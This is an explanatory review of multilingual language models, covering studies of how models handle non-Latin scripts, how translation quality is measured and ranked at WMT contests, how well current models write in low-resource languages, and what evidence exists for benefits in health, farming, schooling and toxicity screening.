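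Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026), in *The Latin Substrate*, looked for this when models rewrite words from one non-Latin script in another. In one example, Llama 2 13B was asked to write the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari. The logit lens showed the fragments "ka", "adu" and "va" in the middle and later layers, roughly spelling the romanised word "kaduva". They then tested about 130 Malayalam words with five target scripts and five models, and found romanised fragments in the last ten layers in every case. They also found such fragments when starting from Greek.

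This part of the evidence is observational and comes from the same lens that seems to exaggerate English. Romanised fragments might appear because Latin tokens are the closest match for a representation of the word's sound. Gurgurov and colleagues accept that the lens doesn't show that the model uses these fragments.

Their other experiments were causal. They took 900 sentences in both native and romanised script, calculated the average difference between the two sets of vectors in each layer, and added it while the model was writing. This changed the output's script but mostly preserved its meaning. For example, Llama 3.1 8B answered a Devanagari question about time management with sensible advice in romanised Hindi.

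The researchers calculated the difference vector using only Hindi and Arabic, but it also switched most other non-Latin scripts they tried, including Greek, Cyrillic and Thai, to Latin. In the opposite direction, the resulting script varied. Polish sometimes switched to Cyrillic, Indonesian to Thai script and French to Arabic script. The vector seems to distinguish Latin from all other scripts, without specifying which of them to use.

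Gurgurov and colleagues then searched for the parts of Llama 3.1 8B that determine which script it writes in. The model's layers contain 1,024 attention heads, which bring information from earlier tokens into the current one. The researchers ran the same prompt in both scripts, copied the output of one head at a time from one run to the other, and measured the change in the odds that the next token would be in Devanagari. A few heads in roughly the last third of the model had large effects. When the researchers tried to produce Latin script instead, they found many small effects but no similar group of heads with large ones.

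They tested the five strongest heads together on 70 new prompts, and recorded how often the answer changed script:

| Change of script | Copied for the first token only | Copied for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Latin to Devanagari | 36% | 100% |
| Devanagari to Latin | 4% | 77% |

Copying only two or three of the heads almost never worked, and neither did copying five random heads. Changing only the first token had much less effect, so the model seems to choose the script again at each token.

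The five heads are enough to make the model write Devanagari, but it can often do so without them. When the researchers switched off the ten strongest heads, the model still answered 80% of Devanagari prompts in Devanagari and answered the other 20% in Latin letters. Switching off the same heads never made it leave Latin script. This supports the idea that Latin is the default and that other scripts need an extra signal. Latin would be a sensible default to learn because most of the training text is in Latin script.

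The asymmetry is only partial, however. The same five heads changed Devanagari to Latin in 77% of cases, so the choice of Latin is more concentrated in the model than the search for individual heads suggested.

Many of the same heads control the choice for Hindi and Arabic. They also worked for most other languages the researchers tried, such as Russian, Greek and Japanese, though less reliably when the target was Latin. The effects were weaker in Llama 3.1 70B, perhaps because more heads contribute to the choice in that model.

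Changing the script can also change the language. In one published example, a user asked the model in Marathi for a short story. With the heads changed to produce Latin letters, the model wrote the story in romanised Hindi, a related language. Romanised Hindi is very common online, so the model may have learned to associate Latin letters more with Hindi than with Marathi. The two scripts of a language can share most of their features and still lead the model to different answers.

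## How well do models translate now, and into how many languages?

The best language models now translate well between dozens of languages. For some language pairs, professional annotators have rated the models' translations above those of human translators. It is harder to tell how far this extends, because the usual ways of scoring translations are less reliable for smaller languages. Much of the evidence comes from WMT, a yearly conference that has run translation contests since 2006.

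### Marking the errors

A sentence can have many good translations, so a grader can't just check a translation against an answer key. In the most trusted method, people who know both languages mark the errors. Suppose a model translates "The museum closes at noon on Mondays" as "El museo abre a mediodía los lunes", which means the museum opens at noon. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator would highlight "abre", label it a mistranslation and rate how serious it is. A formula then turns all the marked errors into a score. Error Span Annotation (ESA) is simpler because the annotator highlights the errors without labelling their type, then uses them as a guide to score the passage from 0 to 100. *Beyond Prompts* (2026), a study of automatic evaluators, calls these two methods the de facto standards at WMT.

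Simpler ratings had misled researchers before. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), a large study in which professionals marked translation errors, cites papers that attribute mistaken claims of human-level machine translation to poor rating practices.

Even careful marking depends on who does it and how. In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026), annotators re-marked translations from eight WMT systems. The contest's own ESA scores had put seven of the eight in one cluster because their scores were too close to separate statistically. The new ESA scores separated the systems into six clusters, and a more detailed method called RATE separated them into seven. Since the contest had also used ESA, much of the difference probably came from the annotators and their instructions rather than the method. The order of the systems also changed from one method to another. On accuracy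 alone, some systems beat the human translation.

### Scoring by computer

Human marking is slow and expensive, so developers mostly rely on automatic scores. BLEU counts the words that a translation shares with a human one, called the reference, and chrF counts the characters. If the reference is "El museo cierra a mediodía los lunes", the mistranslation above shares six of its seven words with it. A correct alternative, "Los lunes, el museo cierra a las doce" ("On Mondays, the museum closes at twelve"), shares only six of its eight, and in a different order, so the wrong translation would get the higher score.

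Trained metrics, such as COMET and MetricX, are neural networks that learned from past examples to predict human scores. Some use a reference translation, and others need only the original text. A third option is to ask a language model, called an LLM judge, to grade the translation.

Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026), in *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, compared trained metrics with LLM judges on about 200 passages from English to Chinese and 200 from English to Russian. Each passage had eight translations by different systems. For every two translations of a passage, the researchers checked whether a scorer put them in the same order as the human ESA scores did, and calculated:

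tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

The best trained metric reached a tau of only 0.05 for Chinese and 0.09 for Russian, where random scores would give about 0. The best LLM judges reached 0.23 and 0.31, though the comparison is not entirely fair because the judges saw two translations side by side and the metrics scored each one alone. The judges also made many mistakes. For Russian, GPT-5.4 picked the translation that people had scored highest 36% of the time, compared with 12.5% for a random choice. Some judges were also sensitive to the order of the translations. Swapping it changed Gemini 3.5 Flash's verdict in 10–14% of cases and the older Gemini 2.5 Flash's in about half.

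Automatic scores are more useful for comparing whole systems, because errors on individual passages partly cancel out. *Hy-MT3* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report on Tencent's latest translation models, reproduces results from WMT's 2026 contest for automatic scorers. The table shows how closely some of these scorers agreed with people across eight translation directions, where 1 means perfect agreement.

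| Scorer | Single passages | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash as judge | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| chrF | 0.60 | 0.89 |
| COMET22 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| xCOMET XXL | 0.54 | 0.82 |
| COMETKiwi22, without a reference | 0.43 | 0.72 |

Character matching ranked translation systems almost as well as an LLM judge did, and better than the trained metrics did. One possible reason is that many developers use trained metrics to improve their systems, which raises scores on those metrics more than it improves translation quality.

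LLM judges can also mark individual errors. *Beyond Prompts* presents an evaluator that found errors as well as human experts did, for about a twentieth of the cost. But the paper tests it only on large languages, such as English, Russian, Chinese and German.

### The 2025 contest

*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) describes a contest with 30 language pairs and 60 systems. Teams submitted 36 systems, and the organisers added the other 24, including popular language models and online translators. Professional annotators judged half of the language pairs, mostly with ESA. They could not judge every system, so the organisers used automatic scores to choose which ones they would see.

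The texts included news, social media threads, fiction and automatic transcripts of speech. The organisers chose recent material to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it. For news, speech and social media, they used a program to estimate, from the original text alone, how hard each document would be to translate, and kept the hardest. Systems received whole documents instead of single sentences.

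Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, winning 14 language pairs. It may have had an advantage, because the organisers let it reason before answering but switched off reasoning for Alibaba's Qwen3-235B to avoid technical errors. Reasoning also made Gemini expensive, and its translations cost about $251, compared with about $32 for GPT-4.1's. Some much smaller systems also did well. Algharb, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3 fine-tuned for translation, came first from English to Chinese.

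Shy-hunyuan-MT, built on a 7-billion-parameter model from Tencent's Hunyuan family, had the best automatic scores in all but one language pair, but people rated it well below the best systems. It was still the strongest entry among openly released models with up to 20 billion parameters. The organisers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that automatic metrics can overrate some systems. These systems produce many translations of a passage and use a metric to choose one, so a similar metric will score the result too highly.

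Human translations were in the top cluster for only six of the 15 language pairs in which annotators compared them with machine translations. They were in the third cluster for English to Russian and the fourth for English to Serbian. Different agencies produced the human translations for different pairs, and some may have done better work than others, so the Serbian result doesn't quite show that machines translate into Serbian better than people do.

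Icelandic was a clear exception. The human translation was alone in the top cluster, 20 points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 100-point ESA scale. Yet its average score from the two LLM judges was one of the lowest for any human translation in the contest. This was probably mostly because of one judge, Command A, which Cohere had not optimised for Icelandic and which scored the translation 15 points lower than GPT-4.1 did. An LLM judge can apparently underrate a very good translation in a language it handles less well.

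The contest's organisers did not use LLM judges or trained metrics to check the human translations in Bhojpuri (spoken in India and Nepal) or Maasai (spoken in Kenya), because nobody had shown that such scores were reliable for these languages. Several weak models, including Llama 3.1 8B, got their best rank of the contest in Maasai. Presumably the stronger models had little advantage there because they were also very weak in Maasai.

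Speech was the hardest kind of text to translate, probably because of errors in the transcripts, and fiction was the easiest. In special tests, even the best systems had trouble with non-standard spelling, technical terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

### What changed in 2026

The 2026 contest covered 23 translation directions. According to WMT (2026), the organisers planned to have people judge all but the obviously broken systems, and to publish no preliminary automatic ranking. They also switched to contrastive evaluation, in which an annotator assesses several translations of the same passage together. *Contrastive ESA* (2026) describes a version of error marking for this kind of evaluation. Systems could also lose marks for ignoring instructions, such as to use a formal tone or keep a web page's formatting.

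The new languages included Northern Sámi, spoken in the far north of Europe, and Ligurian and Ladin, two small languages of Italy. Some translation directions had no human reference. According to WMT, the references that did exist were machine translations that people had corrected or that a program had selected and reviewed.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranks the entries with an automatic scorer. GPT-5.5 and two other general-purpose systems, Wayfinder and Lumen, were consistently near the top, and small open models were near the bottom. Machine translations that people corrected had the best average rank, 1.3, while translations people wrote from scratch averaged 13.3. Either people now translate better by correcting a machine's draft than by starting from scratch, or the scorer scores polished text too highly. The FACET team says only human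 judgments can settle this, and its ranking is not the official human one.

### The newest models compared

Systems had to enter by July 2, before OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Google's Gemini 4 Argon came out. Zheng and colleagues compared those three models with their own in November 2026, using LLMs as judges. Their main score, TransRubric, averages the grades of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.5. Each judge lists the errors it finds, with their type and severity, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The second score, GEMBA, comes from an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-120B. For the tests in the table, the judges also had a reference translation.

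Each cell gives the TransRubric score and then the GEMBA score, both averaged over the two translation directions. Only the first four models reasoned before answering.

| Model | English and 31 common languages | English and 64 further languages | Mandarin and five languages of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8 / 92.1 | 96.6 / 89.4 | 92.2 / 67.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 95.2 / 91.8 | 93.8 / 88.1 | 92.1 / 71.8 |
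| Claude Opus 5.5 | 95.1 / 93.2 | 95.1 / 90.8 | 90.6 / 70.2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 94.6 / 92.3 | 94.1 / 89.4 | 86.9 / 69.8 |
| Hy-MT3 30B | 94.8 / 91.4 | 92.7 / 87.2 | 83.9 / 70.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 93.2 / 90.9 | 85.8 / 81.6 | 50.7 / 55.4 |
| Hy-MT3 1.8B | 88.2 / 86.6 | 77.4 / 74.1 | 71.7 / 60.9 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 84.9 / 83.6 | 59.1 / 56.4 | 26.8 / 33.2 |

The leading models score almost as well on the 64 further languages as on the common ones. By either measure, GPT-6.1 Sol loses less than four points and Claude Opus 5.5 less than three. Smaller general models lose much more. Google's open model Gemma 4 E2B, for example, loses about 26 points.

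Zheng and colleagues call the 64 languages "lower-resource", but these appear to be the languages Tencent added to Hy-MT3, and they include Swedish, Greek, Hungarian and Danish, which have far more text online than others on the list, such as Waray and Bashkir. Yoruba, Hausa and Zulu are not on the list, though each has tens of millions of speakers. A high average across the 64 therefore shows little about how well models translate the smallest languages in the group, and nothing about most African languages. Some models may also have trained on the test sentences, which come from FLORES-200 and have been public since 2022.

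Scores were lower on texts from the 2026 contest. GPT-6.1 Sol got 89.5 on TransRubric and 81.7 on GEMBA, even though Zheng and colleagues left out Northern Sámi, Ligurian and Ladin.

Hy-MT3 30B averaged 91.3 on 5,000 passages from real-world use, but judges found at least one mistranslation in 32% of its translations. They found no fault with 41%, and only 2% scored below 60. Its predecessor, Hy-MT2, had mistranslations in 56%. In one, it mistook the name of a Chinese celebrity, Xia Yuyu, for a phrase about summer rain.

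Errors in the input also make translation harder. In one test, the models translated text that a program had read from images. They were not given the images, so they often could not recover words the program had missed. Hy-MT3 30B scored 45.7 out of 100 and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 52.0, but the test uses stricter marking, so these scores aren't comparable with those above.

### Can a contestant be the judge?

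Tencent designed TransRubric, chose the tests and included its own model in the ranking. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash was one of the two TransRubric judges and was also tested. With reasoning, it had the highest TransRubric average, 94.1, two points ahead of the next model. On GEMBA it came fourth, and Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 83.3. DeepSeek's TransRubric lead may therefore be partly due to a preference for its own style. But it came fifth on TransRubric among models that did not reason, so any such preference isn't always enough to put it first.

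Zheng and colleagues say that Hy-MT3 30B is the best overall among non-reasoning models, and GEMBA supports this. When reasoning models are included, it ranks seventh on both measures, which is impressive for a model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. But its lead among non-reasoning models depends on the choice of tests. A quarter of the overall average comes from translation between Mandarin and other languages of China, which Tencent trained its models for and most competitors probably neglected. Without that quarter, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max would lead the non-reasoning models on both measures.

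The two measures differ most on the languages of China, which in this test are Tibetan, Uyghur, Cantonese, Mongolian in its traditional script and Kazakh in Arabic script. Compared with its scores for translation between English and common languages, GPT-6.1 Sol scores only three points lower on these languages on TransRubric, but 20 points lower on GEMBA. The measures also differ on whether reasoning helps. Reasoning raised Gemma 4 31B from 50.7 to 73.1 on TransRubric but left its GEMBA score at about 55. It raised the TransRubric score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, by 14 points but slightly lowered its GEMBA score.

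GPT-OSS-120B may know too little Tibetan or Uyghur to notice that a translation has improved, or the TransRubric judges may give too much credit to translations that look good. Zheng and colleagues compared TransRubric with human scores on the 2026 contest, but they used Gemini 3.6 Flash as the judge there, not the two models they used for the rest of the report. They also tested the usual two judges against ten annotators with degrees in English, on translations between Chinese and English. For pairs of translations, the judges agreed with expert-corrected scores 59.9% of the time, and the annotators averaged 54.7%. This suggests TransRubric is about as good as a typical annotator for Chinese and English. Neither test included Tibetan, Uyghur or Mongolian, so there is no good evidence that the best models have nearly closed the gap in those languages.

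The differences between Tencent's models are easier to interpret. Hy-MT2 and Hy-MT3 both have a 30-billion-parameter version, but Hy-MT3 supports 102 languages instead of 38. For translation between English and the 64 added languages, that version's TransRubric score rose from 67.8 to 92.7 and its GEMBA score from 67.4 to 87.2. The 1.8-billion-parameter version's TransRubric score rose from 26.9 to 77.4. Both sizes also improved on the common languages, so any interference from the added languages was smaller than the other improvements.

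For many languages with a moderate amount of text, translation quality seems to depend mainly on whether developers train for the language, not on model size. Tower-Plus, a translation model from 2025, has 72 billion parameters but scored only 55.8 on the same test, well below the smallest Hy-MT3. Size matters more for difficult material. On specialised Chinese and English texts, which require a lot of background knowledge, Hy-MT3 30B scored 88.9 and the 1.8-billion-parameter version scored 76.4, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 93.3.

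### Languages that models can read but not write

Omnilingual MT, which Alastruey and colleagues released in March 2026, covers far more languages than Hy-MT3. Its models translate from about 1,600 languages and into about 1,200 with what the researchers call "non-trivial" performance, which is a low standard. The researchers report that the models understand just over 400 languages sufficiently well, compared with about 200 for earlier systems. They also write that the models are close to solving understanding for all 1,600, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of 400.

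Models are worse at writing a language than at understanding it. Alastruey and colleagues tested this by having models translate Bible passages from English into 1,560 languages. Existing models could often understand a small language, but what they wrote in it often bore no resemblance to the correct text. Some of what models write in such languages looks fluent but is unintelligible.

A person who reads Spanish can follow much of a news story in Galician, a closely related language, but could not write one. Translating from Galician is likewise easier for a model than translating into it. To translate Galician into English, a model can work out the meaning from names, familiar words and context, then write in the language it knows best. To translate into Galician, it has to get every word and ending right, and the Spanish word is often wrong. The difference is larger for small languages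 because there is little text to train a model to write them.

Omnilingual MT uses the stronger skill, translating into English, to improve the weaker one, translating out of English, through a method called back-translation. The developers have a model translate genuine text in a small language into English, then train on the pair with the English as the input and the genuine text as the output. The English may contain mistakes, but the text the model learns to write is correct. The developers also searched large collections for sentences with the same meaning in different languages, and commissioned new translations in 108 languages with very little text. They enlarged the tokenizer's vocabulary to 256,000 tokens and improved how it splits words in neglected scripts. When translating, the model can also look up similar sentences that people have already translated.

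The resulting models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, translated as well as or better than a general model with 70 billion. They could write coherently in many more languages than existing models, but in fewer than they could understand.

Round-trip tests, a common way to evaluate translation without a reference, can hide this weakness. A model translates an English sentence into another language and back, and a program compares the result with the original. If the model can understand its own poor Fijian, the English may come back intact. *Frontier AI models score worse than a coin flip on grammar* (RWS, August 2026) reports round-trip results for 70 models in 30 languages. GPT-5.5 did best, but it did worse than chance at telling correct Fijian sentences from incorrect ones. RWS sells language services, so it has an interest in showing that models need expert checking, but it also reports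 that translation quality in low-resource languages has roughly doubled across the models it tested.

Most of the languages in Omnilingual MT still lack a broad test of translation quality. Alastruey and colleagues created a varied set of test texts in 275 languages and collected human ratings for 161 translation directions. For the remaining languages they had to rely mainly on the Bible, and a system that translates scripture well may still do badly with text messages or medicine instructions.

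## Who gains from multilingual models, and how much?

People who can't read English could benefit a lot from a model that answers well in Swahili or Hindi. They could ask it about a fever, a failing crop or a late welfare payment. Many organisations now offer such services, but most of their published results show only how many people use them or how good the answers are. Few studies have measured whether users end up healthier or better off.

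A research team reviewed 54 publications on language AI for public health in Africa, and only two of them showed a measurable improvement. Bizcommunity's *AI chatbots can boost public health in Africa* describes the one system the team found in real use with a measurable effect, a chatbot about COVID-19 vaccines for people in Kenya and Nigeria. More than 22,000 people used it, and it raised their willingness to get vaccinated by 4–5%. But it worked only in English, and most of the other tools were in English or French.

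### Health advice

PROMPTS is a free text-message service for pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya that works on any basic phone. It receives about 15,000 questions a day in English, Swahili and Sheng, a Nairobi dialect that mixes the two, according to WXXI News' *Can an AI chatbot save lives by answering texts about pregnancy?* (2026). The software interprets each question and sends about 7% of messages, or roughly 1,000 a day, straight to a team of 18 nurses as possibly urgent. The nurses also check the quality of the other answers. The service costs its operator, Jacaranda Health, about $2 per user for the pregnancy and the year after birth.

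These figures measure use rather than effects on health. Individual women have recognised signs of pre-eclampsia or newborn jaundice with the help of PROMPTS, but some of them might have gone to a clinic anyway. WXXI News does not report how often the software treats an urgent message as routine.

Better evidence on the quality of answers comes from Rwanda. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers. The workers recorded their questions in Kinyarwanda, and linguists corrected the transcripts and the English translations. Rwandan doctors and nurses and five models wrote answers. Experts rated the answers to about 500 of the questions on 11 criteria, each on a five-point scale.

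In English, Google's Gemini 2 Flash averaged 4.56, which was 0.83 points higher than the doctors. In Kinyarwanda, four of the five models scored an average of 0.15 points lower than in English but still beat the clinicians. The fifth, a medical model called Meditron-70B, produced nothing usable. A Kinyarwanda answer cost more than an English one because it took about 30% more tokens, but it was still less than half a cent, compared with $5.43 for a doctor's answer.

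The comparison with doctors may make the models look better than they are. The experts seemed to prefer long, structured answers, and the doctors wrote short ones. The doctors scored 4.02 for avoiding irrelevant material but only 3.38 for including everything important. A health worker with a patient waiting may still prefer a short answer. The drop of 0.15 points is approximate, because the experts rated different questions in the two languages. The models also received carefully corrected text, while a real service would have to use the speech recogniser's uncorrected output.

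No patient received treatment based on these answers. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* describes a planned follow-up study with Rwandan health workers in the field, but that study is observational, so it won't randomly assign some of them to work without the model. Expert checks of a national service's answers would also be expensive. If each of Rwanda's roughly 60,000 community health workers asked one question every working day, Rutunda and colleagues calculate that the checks would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the original study spent on them.

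A trial in Kenya shows why better answers might not lead to a measurable improvement in health. WKNO's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o checked clinicians' notes in half of nearly 10,000 patient visits. A panel of doctors judged that the clinicians with the tool made better diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failures, such as death or symptoms that didn't go away, were 23% less common with the tool, but they were so rare in both groups that the difference could be due to chance. One of the trial's researchers estimates that it would take about 139,000 people to detect a real effect. The trial didn't test the model in different languages, but a trial of a Kinyarwanda adviser would have the same problem.

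Even a large trial of a health chatbot may not measure the benefit of the chatbot itself. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A community-codesigned LLM-powered chatbot for primary care*, gave a Chinese-language chatbot to 2,113 people in 11 provinces. A randomly chosen half first watched short videos on how to use it. In their conversations with the chatbot, these people showed more awareness of their health needs, scoring 2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.34 for the others. Because everyone used the chatbot, the trial shows only that the videos helped. The researchers had wanted a comparison group that received ordinary care, but too few doctors were available, and those who were available were reluctant to have their consultations recorded.

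The videos helped rural users less (0.53 points) than urban users (0.73 points). In an earlier test in remote mountain areas, only four of ten people could finish a consultation until engineers adapted the chatbot to poor connections. Li and colleagues also report that none of the chatbot's answers contained made-up information, which is hard to believe of a small model from 2024.

People also need services that fit how they already write and look for help. *Designing Around Stigma* (2026) describes a WhatsApp chatbot about menstrual health. In workshops, 30 young women asked that it support Roman Urdu, which is Urdu in Latin letters. Thirteen people then used it for two weeks and sent 403 messages. That is enough data to improve the design but not to measure a benefit. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) describes an Indian organisation whose chatbot never caught on because health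 workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web.

Translating existing medical documents is a more modest use. *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields et al., 2025) compared AI and professional translations of 34 sets of instructions for patients going home from hospital. The Spanish AI translations were about as good as the professional ones on some measures, but the Chinese, Vietnamese and Somali ones were consistently worse. However, most patients who need a professional translation don't get one. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* cites a study in which only 8% of US patients who preferred another language received their instructions in it. For the other 92%, an imperfect translation might be better than English they can't read, unless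 it gets something like a dose wrong.

### Farming, public services and school

The evidence on farming is at an earlier stage. Digital Green's *Cultivating the Future* reports a 2025 survey of farmers who use its advice app, FarmerChat. Within 30 days, 70% had applied some of the advice, and 73% had never used a digital advice service before. Digital Green makes the app, and the survey doesn't show what the farmers would have done without it.

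Researchers have registered randomised trials that could answer this question. *Improving smallholder agriculture with generative AI* covers 600 Kenyan villages and will measure harvests and household income. *Leveraging the Transformational Potential of AI to Empower Small-Scale Farmers in Ethiopia* covers more than 2,600 households in 317 villages, with advice in local languages. *AI Advisory, Risk Communication, and Investment under Uncertainty* covers 240 villages in northern Nigeria, but all the farmers in it can use the AI adviser, so it can't show the effect of access.

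Many farmers would rather speak than type, so speech recognition adds another source of error. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) tested speech recognisers on farmers' questions. GPT-4o judged whether the best recogniser's transcripts were good enough to answer the questions, and rated 12% of them unusable in Telugu, 18% in Hindi and 22% in Odia. It rated another 28% of the Odia transcripts poor, so half of the Odia speakers might get a bad answer however good the model was. The Telugu transcripts had twice the rate of wrong words as the Hindi ones, but GPT-4o rated fewer of them unusable. This may be because Telugu speakers asked shorter questions, or because GPT-4o does not judge both languages equally well.

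Public services can also reach large numbers of people. According to the World Bank's *Can AI give small scale producers the right advice?*, the Indian government's voice chatbot Kisan e-Mitra has resolved, in several languages, more than 8.2 million questions from farmers about payments they are owed. This is better evidence of benefit than the same number of questions about pests would be, because a correct answer about a payment is useful in itself. Figures on how many farmers then got their money would make the evidence more convincing.

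Some of the clearest measured gains come from schools, but not from teaching in pupils' own languages. Google & Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 1,763 pupils in Sierra Leone. Their teachers were asked to use Gemini's tutoring feature in half of their mathematics lessons for eight weeks. The pupils gained 0.258 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The World Bank's *From chalkboards to chatbots* reports that pupils in Nigeria also did better after six weeks with an AI tutor, but the main subject was English. Secondary schools in both countries teach in English, so these trials don't show whether a tutor that speaks Krio or Hausa would work as well.

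### Reasoning, writing and judging

A model used as an adviser or tutor needs to do more than translate. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Multilingual Instruction Shared Task*, tested 20 models on translation and four other skills, covering 30 languages in total. No team submitted a valid entry, so the organisers chose and ran popular models themselves. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, and current ones would presumably do much better.

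The reasoning test used puzzles from the 2024 International Linguistics Olympiad, a contest for secondary school students. In one puzzle, the model sees phrases in Hadza, a language of Tanzania, with their translations, and has to work out how to say "the male impalas' horns". Almost nobody knows the languages in these puzzles, so the solver has to reason instead of remembering. The organisers gave the same puzzles in 15 languages, and a perfect score was 100 points.

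| Model | English | Spanish | Korean | Estonian | Persian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.3 | 40.3 | 40.9 | 32.5 | 29.4 | 28.8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.6 | 33.8 | 26.3 | 27.0 | 26.3 | 26.2 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20.5 | 29.0 | 15.3 | 29.4 | 21.8 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 21.1 | 15.6 | 12.8 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 16.0 |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 13.5 | 10.4 | 8.4 | 1.8 | 4.4 | 8.1 |

The best human contestant scored 79, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would barely have won a bronze medal. But its ability carried over well to other languages, and it scored higher in Persian than almost every other model did in any language. Only five of the 20 models did best in English, and Claude did worst in it. Kocmi and colleagues suggest that other languages might prompt a model to draw on more useful knowledge, or that the models' answers were so uncertain that a second run in the same language could have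 changed the scores just as much. The second explanation would explain some of the odder results, such as GPT-4.1 scoring twice as high in Estonian as in Korean.

The smallest models lost much more outside the largest languages, partly because they didn't follow the instructions or put the answer in the required format. All 15 languages have a fair amount of text online, so the test doesn't measure reasoning in Yoruba or Tigrinya.

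In the writing test, native speakers of ten languages rated answers to requests such as writing a news article about a new shopping centre. GPT-4.1 did best, scoring 6.24 out of 7 for following instructions and 5.94 for sounding natural. All 16 models scored lowest on naturalness, which also had the widest gap between the best and worst models. When models summarised shop and restaurant reviews, they did well in German, French and Chinese but had most trouble with Japanese. In Egyptian Arabic, only Gemini, GPT-4.1 and Claude averaged above 5. A common fault in the summaries was writing in the wrong language or dialect.

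How natural a text sounds is hard to measure because people disagree. In *Comparative Evaluation of Gemini 3.0- and ChatGPT 5.0-Generated Regional Language Informed Consent*, two raters scored consent forms for eye surgery. For the Hindi forms, one rater gave Gemini 8.0 and ChatGPT 7.2, while the other gave Gemini 7.7 and ChatGPT 8.8. With only five operations and two raters, the study can't show which model writes better Hindi.

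As with translations, LLM judges are better at comparing whole models than at comparing single answers. In the writing test, the best judges agreed with people about which of two models was better 95% of the time, but they agreed about which of two answers to the same request was better only about 57% of the time. When judging the summaries, GPT-4.1 gave perfect marks to nearly everything several of the models wrote.

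### Screening text for abuse

Multilingual models can also make other systems safer. A website that wants to remove threats and hate speech needs moderators who can read them, and for many languages it has few or none. A classifier that works in every language could at least find the messages most worth checking.

Researchers usually measure such a classifier by its ROC AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The classifier gives each sentence a score, and a moderator flags everything above some threshold. The curve shows, for every possible threshold, the share of toxic sentences flagged against the share of harmless ones flagged by mistake. The area under it equals a simple probability:

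AUC = P(a random toxic sentence scores higher than a random harmless one)

Suppose two toxic sentences score 0.9 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The toxic sentence scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one toxic and one harmless sentence, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect classifier would get 1.

Classifiers marketed as multilingual can do very badly in some languages. In *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a widely available one had an AUC of 0.81 in Russian but 0.46 in Hindi and 0.42 in Kannada, both worse than guessing. In 12 of 16 languages, translating the text into English before classifying it worked better than using existing classifiers directly. This is a practical gain from better translation, but it requires a system that can translate the language well.

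OmniTOX, which Alastruey and colleagues released with their translation models, detects toxic sentences without translating them first. A separate model turns each sentence, in any of about 1,600 languages, into 1,024 numbers that represent its meaning. A very small classifier then uses these numbers to estimate whether the sentence is toxic. The researchers trained the classifier on about 60,000 labelled sentences in 30 languages, about 40% of them in English or Spanish.

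Across those 30 languages, OmniTOX had an average AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.80 for its predecessor. Results for individual languages ranged from 0.664 to 0.972. Suppose a moderator sets the threshold to catch 80% of toxic sentences, and the scores of toxic and harmless sentences each follow a bell curve of the same width.

| AUC | Harmless sentences flagged by mistake |
|---|---|
| 0.972 (best language) | 3% |
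| 0.86 (average) | 25% |
| 0.664 (worst language) | 60% |

If 20 of every 1,000 messages were toxic, a classifier with the average AUC would flag 16 of them along with about 240 harmless ones. That would cut a moderator's reading by about three-quarters, but the classifier would be wrong too often to delete messages on its own.

OmniTOX may also work in the other 1,570 or so languages. A version that Alastruey and colleagues trained only on English and Spanish averaged 0.82 across all 30 languages, compared with 0.85 for the same design trained on all 30. Most of the ability evidently transferred to the other languages without any examples in them.

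But the researchers tested these 30 languages because labelled data existed for them, and such languages probably also have more text for the underlying model to learn from. Results could be much worse in a language like Dopadhola, spoken in Uganda. The training examples may also lack insults that depend on local history or customs. And without labelled sentences in a language, a moderator can't tell where to set the threshold, even if the classifier ranks the messages well. The developers would need native speakers to label at least a few hundred messages in each language.

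### Who is left out

A model that gives advice has to write in a language as well as read it, whereas a classifier only has to read it. Alastruey and colleagues had people rate translations between larger and smaller languages, on a scale where 2 means that crucial information is missing or wrong. The strongest existing systems averaged 2.69 when translating into the larger language and only 1.61 when translating into the smaller one. The new models raised these scores to 3.26 and 2.99. That is a big improvement for smaller languages, but a score of 2.99 is still far from good enough for advice about medicines.

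This leaves some people with a service that understands their questions but can't answer them properly. *Sunflower* (2025) describes a model built for Ugandan languages and tested by volunteer speakers. When the volunteers wrote in Dopadhola, the model sometimes replied in Acholi, a related language with more training text. It also made frequent mistakes with single words and generally didn't understand slang.

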